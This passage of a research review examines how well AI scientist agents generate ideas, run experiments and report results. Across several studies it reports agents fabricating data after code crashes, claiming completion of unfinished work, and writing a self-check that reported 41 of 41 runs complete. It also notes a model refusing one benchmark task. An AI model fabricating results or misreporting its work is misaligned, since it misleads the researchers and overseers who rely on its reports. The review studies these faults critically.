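$B$ would be 0 if every idea were identical. The AI ideas averaged 0.554 and an equal number of human papers from the same areas averaged 0.599, so the AI ideas were about 7.5% less spread out. The gap appeared for every model, every method, and all of the 12 fields except mathematics. Mixing models did not close the gap, since ideas from different models were only 0.570 apart on average.

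The ideas also stayed close to the five starting papers. Their average distance from the center of those papers was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. Tang and Yang had a language model separate each idea into a question and its methods. Of the ideas, 90.4% used a method that was not in the starting papers, but only 10.5% addressed a question that was not in them. This comparison covered only the five papers, so the 90.4% is not evidence that the methods were new to science.

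The breadth result is more convincing than the distance result. The agents had to work from all five starting papers, whereas a human paper can cite one of them in passing and be about something else, which would inflate the human distance. Embeddings may also pick up wording and format, so ideas that models write to a template could look more alike than they are, which could explain part of the 7.5% gap.

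Four of the five models were small open ones with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth, GPT-5.4, was much stronger. Its ideas were the least spread out, at 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers, but they were the only ones that fell among human papers cited about as often as the human follow-up work. The stronger model seems to have produced ideas in more highly cited areas without covering a wider range, though one model is weak evidence for a trend.

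### The 936-agent experiment

In these studies, the agents worked alone and mostly proposed ideas without testing them. By contrast, from August 19 to November 12, 2026, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server, ran their own experiments, and criticized each other's work. The primary source for this work is the preprint *A Society of AI Scientists*, by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes it in detail.

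People supplied the hardware, budgets and broad topics. The agents chose the hypotheses and study designs and wrote 936 studies with code and data. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most of the experiments trained or examined language models with at most 14 billion parameters. The agents exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they created. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Once negative results received the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited both equally often.

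The starkest comparison concerns continual learning, the problem of training a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones. This was the agents' largest topic. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers that major conferences had accepted in 2025 and 2026. Times Higher Education reports that 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies, but doesn't mention that these figures cover only continual learning. Maier adds that 76% of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test setup that the agent had built, and proposed no solution.

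A second comparison set 202 agent papers against human preprints on matching subjects from the same months and found a small gap in novelty. Two Gemini models read the texts without the authors' names and scored them out of 10. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, gives average novelty scores of 7.05 for the agents and 7.45 for the humans. The agents averaged higher on experimental rigor (9.02 to 7.00) and on calibration, meaning how well the claims matched the evidence (9.32 to 7.23).

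Those ratings should be treated with caution as evidence for or against the agents. The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints. The experiment also produced strong evidence against judges that only read text, since all 21 such setups that the researchers tested failed a basic check involving scrambled words.

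A journal founded by one laboratory's agents in the final week gives a closer look at this problem. Reviewers working only from the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions openly described the limitation. An agent editor then turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into programs and ran them on the authors' data, which separated serious flaws from harmless ones far better than reading had. Major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and supposedly minor ones did so in 24 of 120.

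The agents were weaker at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. This is hard to reconcile with a calibration score of 9.32, and it suggests that the Gemini judges scored text highly for sounding careful.

Sharing results did little to widen the search. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early high-scoring result. The experiment covered only computational work. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, a Vietnamese news report, points out that the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened.

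### When the agent forms the question

If human-set topics held the agents back, letting an agent choose its own question should help. Ko Fujimura of Otsuma Women's University tried this in October 2026 with the unfiltered system described earlier. In the five final runs reported in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the research agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. People set only a broad area, societal problems that open data could address. The agent listed at least six recent technologies, worked out what each made possible in other fields, and wrote at least 12 questions. It discarded questions that failed checks, such as whether the answer followed from the definitions, and got a critique from another model before choosing one.

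The five runs produced 77 candidate questions across nine fields, from health to cultural heritage, but their choices overlapped even though no run had access to the others. All five listed AlphaEarth, a Google DeepMind model that summarizes satellite images, and four based their study on this kind of satellite data. The last two both studied wetlands with the same US inventory. Fujimura attributes this overlap partly to the procedure, which required a recent technology with public outputs and public data to check the answers against, and few resources meet those conditions.

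Two language models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, gave the finished papers average novelty scores of 3.0 and 2.2 out of 5, respectively. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. These are again ratings by language models, but readers can see the convergence on satellite data without relying on them.

The instructions strongly steered the agent in the 13 development runs. In the first run, which specified no research area, it listed two ideas, chose a classical probability problem, and finished in 12 minutes of the three hours allowed. When Fujimura set the field to computer science, the studies stayed within computer systems and AI tools. In one of these runs, seven of 15 candidates concerned compression, storage and caching, apparently because the instructions limited the agent's own storage and computing. After a revision replaced the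 field with one sentence about societal problems, 14 of the next 15 candidates concerned such problems. Other parts of the instructions changed too, so these are not controlled comparisons. Still, the sentence that a person writes at the start seems to largely determine where the agent looks for ideas, and varying it may be the easiest way to broaden a set of runs.

### Most human papers are incremental too

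Holding AI-generated ideas to a standard that most research fails would be unfair. Liu and colleagues argue that most science consists of incremental follow-ups and that a filter should not penalize them. Their data include 160 ICLR submissions for which a reviewer said an earlier paper had already established one of the contributions. The conference accepted 62 of them.

The objection mostly holds for single ideas. After the ideas were carried out, the Stanford reviewers scored the AI ones 4.73 for novelty and the human ones 4.90, a difference that could easily be chance. The 936-agent papers scored 0.4 points out of 10 below ordinary preprints. The gap was large, 20% against 89%, only in the comparison with papers that conferences had selected partly for novelty. The agents' studies had not gone through such selection.

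Selection probably accounts for a good part of the gap, but the agents probably still trailed ordinary human submissions on this topic by a wide margin. ICLR accepted 32% of submissions in 2025. If 89% of accepted papers introduced something new and no rejected paper did, the share among all submissions would be about 28% (0.32 × 0.89), not far above the agents' 20%. But it is hard to believe that no rejected paper had a new method or concept, and if half of them did, the share would be about 62%.

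The objection is weaker when ideas are judged as a group. Tang and Yang compared the agents' output with human papers from the same areas, not with award-winning work. Most of those papers were presumably incremental, yet they still varied more than the agents' output. The Stanford agent generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 5% remained after near-duplicates were removed. Human researchers differ in training, equipment and interests, which leads them to make different incremental advances. Many copies of one model, given similar instructions, tend to make the same ones, so running more copies adds fewer new ideas than the number of papers suggests.

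## Can they answer an open research question, and are they getting better at it?

A researcher with a new idea still has to decide what evidence would answer the question, notice when an approach is failing, and judge when the answer is good enough to publish. The most direct test of whether agents can do this is a shadow evaluation, in which an agent gets the research question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade its answer. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues introduced the method in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026).

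### Two shadow evaluations

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper is about whether a language model's stable patterns of behavior can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The TabPFN paper is about building a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data, before the right answers are known. The papers' authors wrote the questions for the agent and avoided hinting at promising approaches.

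The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. For each question it had six days, $3,000 of model credits, separate credits for renting GPUs, and full access to a virtual machine and the web. It could delegate work to subagents, one of which reviewed the finished PDF as a conference referee would. People fixed a bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline from five days to six, and asked for a more readable rewrite, but they gave no scientific help.

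Both papers failed. David Africa gave the Personas paper 2 out of 6, a reject. Africa thought the question useful and the approach fairly original, but found the choice of traits, measures and data hard to justify. Viet Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject. The agent had tried a handful of signals from inside the model and found that none worked. It then concluded that no internal signal could work, which Nguyen called "a huge leap".

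The agents did the earlier parts of the work well. Both graders were impressed by the literature reviews and said the first hypotheses resembled their own early ones. The agents also repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. Before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but neither agent did.

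### What went wrong during the runs

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five failure modes. One was poor judgment about what a top conference would accept as evidence. In the Personas run, the agent picked five traits by hand, including "cheerful" and "verbose". It trained the model on text typical of each trait, then measured each trait mainly by counting its typical words. Africa pointed out that this measure could be circular.

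The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. Their own reviewer never accepted a draft, and they mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, where a researcher might have redesigned the experiments. The resulting drafts were honest but not very interesting. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "weak reject".

The agents were also bad at backtracking. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of looking for a seventh, it set out to argue that no such detector could exist. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure.

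Both agents managed their resources poorly. They left more than half their model credits unspent, although they could check the balance at any time. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

The last failure mode was instruction drift, in which an agent acknowledges a rule early on and later ignores it. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The team had also set rules on how long to explore before writing. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

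The team reran the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the problem. This agent tested its ideas on a real dataset that had shifted over time, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But it spent most of its $3,000 budget on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing, and the money ran out in just over two days. The team judged that this agent made no novel contribution either, though they report no grade from Nguyen for its run.

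Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate. Before the runs, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. If that was right, the chance that both papers would fail was about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The logs are better evidence than the grades, because most of the faults appeared in all the runs, including two earlier trial runs.

The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred way of answering each question. In a comment he marked as not for the review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper missed the point of his own. But the AI reviewers, who had not seen the human papers, found many of the same faults, including the hand-picked traits. This suggests that the low grades weren't mainly due to bias. Nobody graded a paper people had written in six days, so it is unclear how well a human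 team would have done in that time. But lack of time is unlikely to explain the Opus 4.8 results, since both agents gave up on their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours.

### How agents treat evidence

A much larger study of older models, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), found similar habits. It covered more than 25,000 runs in eight domains, using agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. In some domains, such as molecular simulation, the agent mostly had to carry out a known procedure. In others, it had to work out something hidden, such as which metal ions were in a simulated solution, with a limited amount of sample to test.

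The researchers then analyzed a sample of the agents' written reasoning traces. Sonnet 4.5 labeled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments, and linked related steps into a graph. In 53% of the traces, the agent made an untested claim, meaning a hypothesis with no test linked to it. In 68%, it gathered a piece of evidence and then ignored it, and in 71% it never updated a belief. Only 7% of traces included several independent tests of the same hypothesis.

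The labels seem reliable, since human experts agreed with them about as often as with each other. It is less clear how serious these failures are. Agents ignored evidence most often in the procedural domains (82% of traces), where much of the output may not matter and there may be no belief to revise. The hypothesis-driven domains are more worrying, because agents made untested claims in 63% of those traces and ignored evidence in 60%. Ríos-García and colleagues report these rates only for agents, so we don't know what the rates would be in a chemist's notes.

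They also report that in the two hardest domains, an agent's chance of succeeding on all six attempts was below 5%. Even an agent that succeeds 60% of the time would succeed six times in a row only 4.7% of the time, so the figure adds little to the single-run success rate.

### TasteVal

The agents' best result comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests a narrower skill, how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results when somebody else has set the problem. The eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, come from AI development. The model describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Opus 4.8, runs it on one GPU and reports back. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours in total. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, and the best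 human attempt at each task became the baseline.

The main measure compares how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}.$$

$s$ is the final score of whichever run ended lower, and $C(s)$ is the GPU time a run used to reach it, counting the whole budget for the lower run. If the expert finishes at some score after 40 hours and the model passes that score after 20, $M$ is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn average $M$ over six runs per task and then over the tasks.

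Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so it needed less than half as much computing as the best expert attempts. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight. Still, the comparison is demanding because it sets the model's average run against the best human attempt.

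Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' submissions. None contained a new component. The experts' submissions didn't either, and 72% of them combined published components without changing them. TasteVal therefore shows a model outperforming experts at research that didn't require inventing anything, and it doesn't show that people are better at inventing.

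The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs first measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later discarded any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The 25,000-run study used much older models, so these transcripts suggest that weak handling of evidence persists in newer models.

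### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on the work its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October version of the test with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported new results in November. None of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

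Two of the Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. But on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch set the standard and graded the work itself, so another employer might have been easier to satisfy. But these faults closely resemble those Opus 4.8 showed in the shadow evaluations, and they appeared in the strongest public models of November 2026.

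### Why the results differ

Newer models explain part of the gap between TasteVal and the shadow evaluations, but probably not most of it. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 4.8, which failed both shadow evaluations, and it scored 0.84, statistically indistinguishable from the best expert attempts. Much the same model was therefore roughly level with experts at improving a score but far below them at answering an open question.

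TasteVal supplies the problem, the data and a score after every successful experiment, so a bad idea quickly leads to a bad score. In the shadow evaluations, no score showed that six hand-designed statistics were a poor test of a general claim. The agent had to recognize that itself, or take its reviewers seriously enough to start again.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of the score directly. On four tasks, they hid the scoring function and told the model only that a hidden score existed. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell by a similar proportion. With so few tasks, the drops are not statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison could see the score. But the drops are consistent with the other evidence, and even these tasks gave the model a fixed problem to solve.

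How the work is scored matters too. Efficiency on TasteVal is an average, so a strong run can make up for a weak one. Epoch asks whether each piece of work is good enough to use, so a model can do most of a task well and still fall short every time. Research papers are more like Epoch's tasks, because one unsound experiment can ruin an otherwise competent paper. In a later test of nine models on 15 open scientific problems, none of the 135 papers met every condition set by the people who posed the problems, according to Сизов of Inc. Russia.

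Agents may still be able to do useful research without a numerical score. Some of the results in the Purdue swarm experiment came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that failed the TabPFN rerun, and Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part of the output they checked. The Purdue agents worked mostly on theory, where they could test a claim by proving it. They could also choose problems that suited them, whereas the shadow agents had to answer the question they were given. But no outside expert has graded the Purdue drafts as conference papers, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

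TasteVal does not test the further skill of choosing a worthwhile problem. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests part of that skill by having models choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's labels only about 77% of the time, so even a very good judge could not expect a perfect score. At OpenAI, people still seem to do most of the work of choosing problems. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI staff said that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mainly from people, though one researcher credited an agent with suggesting important ideas.

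### Are they getting better?

Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a failure is evidence about one model on one date and is most informative when someone repeats the test on later models. Nobody has yet published a series of shadow evaluations, so the evidence for a trend comes from other tests.

TasteVal has the longest series, with 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The compute efficiency of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of their final results, regardless of compute used, has doubled about every 15 months throughout. The two rates can differ because scores usually rise fast at first and then flatten. If an expert uses the second half of the compute budget for one small gain, a model that gets slightly further in the first half has saved half the compute. The quality trend is the better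 guide for readers who want better answers, and the efficiency trend matters most to laboratories that are short of GPUs.

On CORE-Bench, agents reproduce published computational studies from their code and data. Kirgis and colleagues say that models in open-source scaffolds can now do this far better than they could two years ago, and a 2026 follow-up by several of the same researchers describes the benchmark as saturated. This is real progress at a necessary part of research, but the agent only has to reach an answer that already exists. A saturated benchmark also can't measure further gains. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation group METR find that the skills most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

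Scores on Terminal-Bench Science, a newer benchmark of scientific work for agents, still leave room for improvement. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* gives 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 52.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, both released in September 2026. In November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported 74.6% for Claude Mythos 5.2. That is 22 points above Fable 5.1 after about two months, but Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable, so some of the gain may come from refusing fewer tasks rather than from better research ability. The November report also gives GPT-6 Astra 68.1%, 3.5 points higher than in the earlier report.

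Epoch has run its test twice. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with 65% each. If the grading stayed the same, Anthropic's next model scored 17 points higher a month later, while OpenAI's next model did not improve. Anthropic's gain is encouraging for anyone hoping to use these systems, but two rounds are too few to tell whether it will continue.

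The AI Scientist's series is the only one of these in which the output is a complete research paper. Yamada and colleagues ran the system with models of different ages and found that newer models produced higher-scoring papers, a correlation far too strong to be chance. Papers from the most recent models approached the borderline for acceptance at a workshop. But the scores came from the system's own Automated Reviewer, which never runs the code, so it could give higher marks to a newer model that writes better about equally weak experiments. Outside experts could test how much of the rise is real by grading a sample of old and new papers without knowing which model wrote each.

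One repeated test shows little sign of progress at exploration. Epoch AI has models play a complex board game many times, taking notes between games, and encourages them to try different decks of cards. There are 32 broad types of deck, but each model used a single type in at least half of its exploratory games, and newer models did not clearly try a wider range. A board game is very different from laboratory research, but the shadow agents also settled early on one approach. The ability to explore may improve more slowly than skills that a benchmark rewards directly.

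### Does the model or the scaffold set the limit?

A fault in the scaffold might be easy to fix, but a fault in the model may require better training. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the model. In their analysis of which runs succeeded, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%. But they compared only two scaffolds, both simple loops that differ mainly in how the agent writes down its actions, while the models ranged from GPT-4o to the much newer Sonnet 4.5. This design was likely to show a large effect of the model and a small effect of the scaffold.

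Their second experiment, in which agents continued from the opening steps of an earlier successful run, is stronger evidence. In some procedural tasks, one or two good steps raised the success rate. In the hypothesis-driven tasks, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. If a correct start doesn't help with these tasks, better instructions are unlikely to help much.

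A scaffold can change what an agent does. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent with an ordinary planning scaffold spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. With a scaffold built around explicit hypotheses and beliefs, the agent went through the full cycle of hypothesis, test and belief update, and tied every change of belief to a piece of evidence. This makes its reasoning much easier to inspect, but doesn't show that its conclusions were more often right.

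Changing the scaffold had modest effects on TasteVal. Opus 4.8 did about equally well whether it worked through a separate coding agent or wrote the code itself. A scaffold that made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran raised its efficiency by a factor of 1.38, about as much as six weeks of model progress at the recent rate. That estimate was uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero, and the scaffold also raised the cost by 53%. Kirgis and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 rewrite their scaffold after the trial runs, with limited success. The model made broad changes based on single examples, one of the habits the rewrite was meant to correct.

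ScientistTwo is a possible counterexample, since it ran partly on Opus 4.8 and beat the published method on most of its problems. Its success could be due to its scaffold, an easier task, or both. The scaffold handles several decisions that the shadow agents made badly, such as when to drop an idea and when to run more experiments. The task was easier because each problem came with a metric that showed when an idea had failed.

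The shadow evaluations also cast doubt on one of ScientistTwo's quality scores, the one from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which served as its held-out check. Kirgis and colleagues found that this was the most lenient reviewing tool their agents used. It recommended accepting early drafts of papers whose final versions the experts rejected. This problem does not affect ScientistTwo's measured gains on benchmarks or its ratings by human reviewers.

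Running ScientistTwo's scaffold on a shadow question, with Opus 4.8 and no metric supplied, would help distinguish between the explanations. If the system explored for longer but still drew sweeping conclusions from a few hand-picked examples, the scaffold would have fixed the problem with backtracking, and the model's judgment would be the remaining limit.

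## How often are their results wrong or unsupported?

An agent that handles evidence badly will get some results wrong, and it may also write up work it never did. Some of these faults are much easier to find than others, so it helps to count four kinds separately:

- Failed code is a program that crashes or never finishes.
- Wrong analysis comes from a program that runs but doesn't test what it was meant to test.
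- Overclaiming is drawing a conclusion that the results don't support.
- Fabrication is reporting work that the system did not do, or numbers that its own records contradict, whether or not it intends to mislead.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) encountered all four when they tried the first version of The AI Scientist, as they report in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They ran it on a May 2024 release of GPT-4o and asked for ways to save energy in recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They supplied a starting program, one small dataset of film ratings and two seed ideas, and the system added ten more ideas.

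Five of the 12 ideas failed because the system could not fix its own code. One experiment that did run tested a variant of cross-validation that uses less computing. Cross-validation is a standard way to estimate how well a model will do on new data. The plan was to split the data into two, three, four and five parts. The program used two parts every time and never reran the standard method for comparison, which made the variant look better. Beel and colleagues point out that the variant can save computing but can't improve performance. Another of the system's papers claimed that an algorithm saved energy because training time had fallen from 116 seconds to 115, although memory use had risen. Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

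These rates come from a 2024 model working with one dataset and one starting program, so they are mainly of historical interest. But the papers looked better than they were. Beel and colleagues compare them to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, and think an instructor who didn't look at the code might pass them.

Newer systems still make mistakes that are hard to notice. *Plausible but Wrong* tested an astrophysics agent in an April 2026 case study. On a task about the galaxy NGC 3198, all five trials ran to completion, but the answers scored 0.05 for agreement with published values, compared with 0.97 on a supernova task. The evaluators also failed the agent on transparency about its failures. *SciWorkBench* (2026) describes an agent that ran convergence checks, which should show whether a numerical answer depends on how finely the program calculates it.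 The agent's checks confirmed only that the runs had finished. Systems also still overclaim, as in the 936-agent experiment's treatment of null results and Kosmos's interpretations of its findings.

### From failed code to invented data

An agent may fabricate results if its code fails and it still has to hand in a paper. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ten research tasks based on machine-learning workshops. In eight, it reported results that relied on synthetic or placeholder data. In the logs, this tended to happen after a program crashed or software was missing. The agent then wrote code to generate plausible results and carried on, even when explicitly instructed not to fabricate.

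With only ten tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and an AI judge did the counting. Comparing that judge with the human reviewers is more useful for now than the rate itself. The humans mostly read the papers and caught some cases because a number looked wrong, such as a random method scoring 0.65 where chance would give about 0.5. The AI judge could also inspect the code and logs, and it found more cases.

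Invented references are easier to catch, because anyone can search for them. In October 2025, researchers from Stanford and the company Together AI held Agents4Science, an online conference at which an AI system had to be the main author of every paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated web search for every reference in the 253 complete submissions. About 56% of the submissions had at least one reference flagged as possibly invented. A failed search doesn't prove that a reference is fake, so some of those submissions may contain no invented references. But the papers had human co-authors, who had evidently not checked every reference.

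The organizers accepted 48 papers. AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. This suggests that human involvement improved the papers, although the authors themselves estimated how much of the work AI did.

Invented references may be getting rarer. In the ScientistTwo audit, only about 1% of references were invented even without the correction agents, though this is a share of references, not of papers.

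### Do agents report their failures?

*FrontierChallenge* (2026) tested twelve models on 97 scientific workflows, with goals and data that people had fixed in advance. Apodex, which developed the test, included one of its own models. Each task required the agent to deliver specified files, such as tables, figures, code and a report. The best systems, running GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, each completed 20 of the 97 tasks in full.

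Apodex then examined the final messages of 970 runs in Claude Code. Of the 849 runs that fell short, 641 (75.5%) ended with a claim of completion, as did 90.1% of the runs that passed. Such a claim is almost worthless as evidence that a run passed, because about 14.5% of the runs that ended with one passed, compared with about 12.5% of all runs.

The 75.5% figure makes the agents sound more dishonest than they were. A run failed if it missed any requirement, and many failed runs came close to passing. On the electrochemistry and environmental tasks, the best average score was 94.9 out of 100, yet no run passed. Apodex also identified claims of completion by their wording, so it may have counted messages that went on to admit a gap. But 61.2% of the runs scoring below 50 still claimed completion, and a missing file or two can't explain scores that low.

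Error messages did not predict failure either. At least one tool error occurred in 94.2% of the passing runs and 80.7% of the others. Agents often recover from a crash, so failed code is probably the least worrying of the four faults unless the agent hides it.

### Fifteen open problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest test so far of whether agents' papers match the work behind them. For this test, ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. They also specified what a successful paper would have to do. About half of the problems have no single score to improve. For example, one is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

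The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and a task description that stated every condition, so hidden requirements can't explain the failures. They had internet access and no time limit, and the researchers restarted them up to five times to review and improve their work. Nine models each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 papers.

Lee and colleagues graded each paper on three conditions. Integrity means the paper is free of fabrication and unverifiable claims. Completeness means the agent delivered everything needed to grade the work. Sufficiency means the work meets the scientist's standard for success. Each condition consists of specific questions, such as whether the numbers in the paper trace back to a log. A paper meets a condition under strict grading if it passes every question, and under looser grading if it passes at least 90% of them.

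No paper met all three conditions under strict grading. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed on integrity, only one was complete, and none fully met the scientist's standard. The table shows how many of each model's 15 papers passed.

| Model | Integrity, strict | Integrity, 90% | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
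| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The looser grading helps separate technicalities from deeper problems. Nine of Claude Opus 5.5's papers pass on integrity under it, up from four under the strict grading, so five papers failed on only a few questions. The six models with no strict passes have none under the looser grading either. They passed only 54% to 67% of the integrity questions, so a single harsh question can't explain their results.

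The completeness failures are the least worrying. In 128 papers, required files or records were missing or inadequate. The requirements included a plan timestamped before the evaluation, which many good papers by humans would also lack.

The integrity failures are much more serious. In 90 papers, the text did not match the code. In 85, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68, the agent claimed to have finished work it had not done. Many papers had more than one of these faults. Contradicted numbers and false claims of finished work both count as fabrication under the definition above, so at least 63% of the papers contained fabrication. Only two papers presented hard-coded results as computed ones.

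A false claim can come from a careless check rather than an attempt to deceive. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from that program, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned experiments had never started. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found similarly lenient self-checking in 58. In 34, the agent recognized that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution, much as the agents in the shadow evaluations did.

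### How far to trust the judge

An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded every paper four times. A paper passed a question only if at least three of the four gradings agreed. In a sample of 52 papers, GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% the same overall grade all four times, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Consistent grades can still be wrong, so Lee and colleagues also had the scientists read papers by three of the agents without knowing which agent wrote each one. The judge's assessments matched all 41 of the scientists' judgments about whether a paper had met its goal. Averaged over papers, they also matched about 80% of the weaknesses the scientists raised, counting only those the judge's questions covered, and 69% of the scientists' comments on quality and impact.

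This is good support for the finding that no paper did what the scientists had asked, but weaker support for the integrity results, because Lee and colleagues did not ask the scientists to compare the papers with their logs. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, also ranked first, and the scientists' sample did not include its papers. Epoch found in tests that models tend to prefer their own output, so Astra's 11 passes need confirmation from another judge. Self-preference would not explain most of the other models' failures, and outsiders can check those failures because the team has released the runs.

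If the grades are roughly right, integrity is improving quickly. Claude Opus 5 reported numbers that contradicted its records in 14 of its 15 papers, compared with five papers for Claude Opus 5.5, three for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-6 Astra. Scientific quality is further behind, since only four of GPT-6 Astra's papers came within 10% of the scientist's standard.

### How often are people wrong?

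Lee and colleagues report no results for human papers on the same test, so it isn't clear how many would pass. The closest human comparisons come from studies of replication and peer review.

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 published psychology studies. Statistically significant effects appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications. In a smaller project by Camerer and colleagues (2016), 11 of 18 laboratory economics experiments (61%) replicated.

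A failed replication is weaker evidence of a fault in a study than a reported number that contradicts the study's log. An honest study can find a false effect by chance, and a replication can miss a real one. These figures therefore show that many results published by human researchers are unreliable, but not that those researchers fabricate results as often as the agents did.

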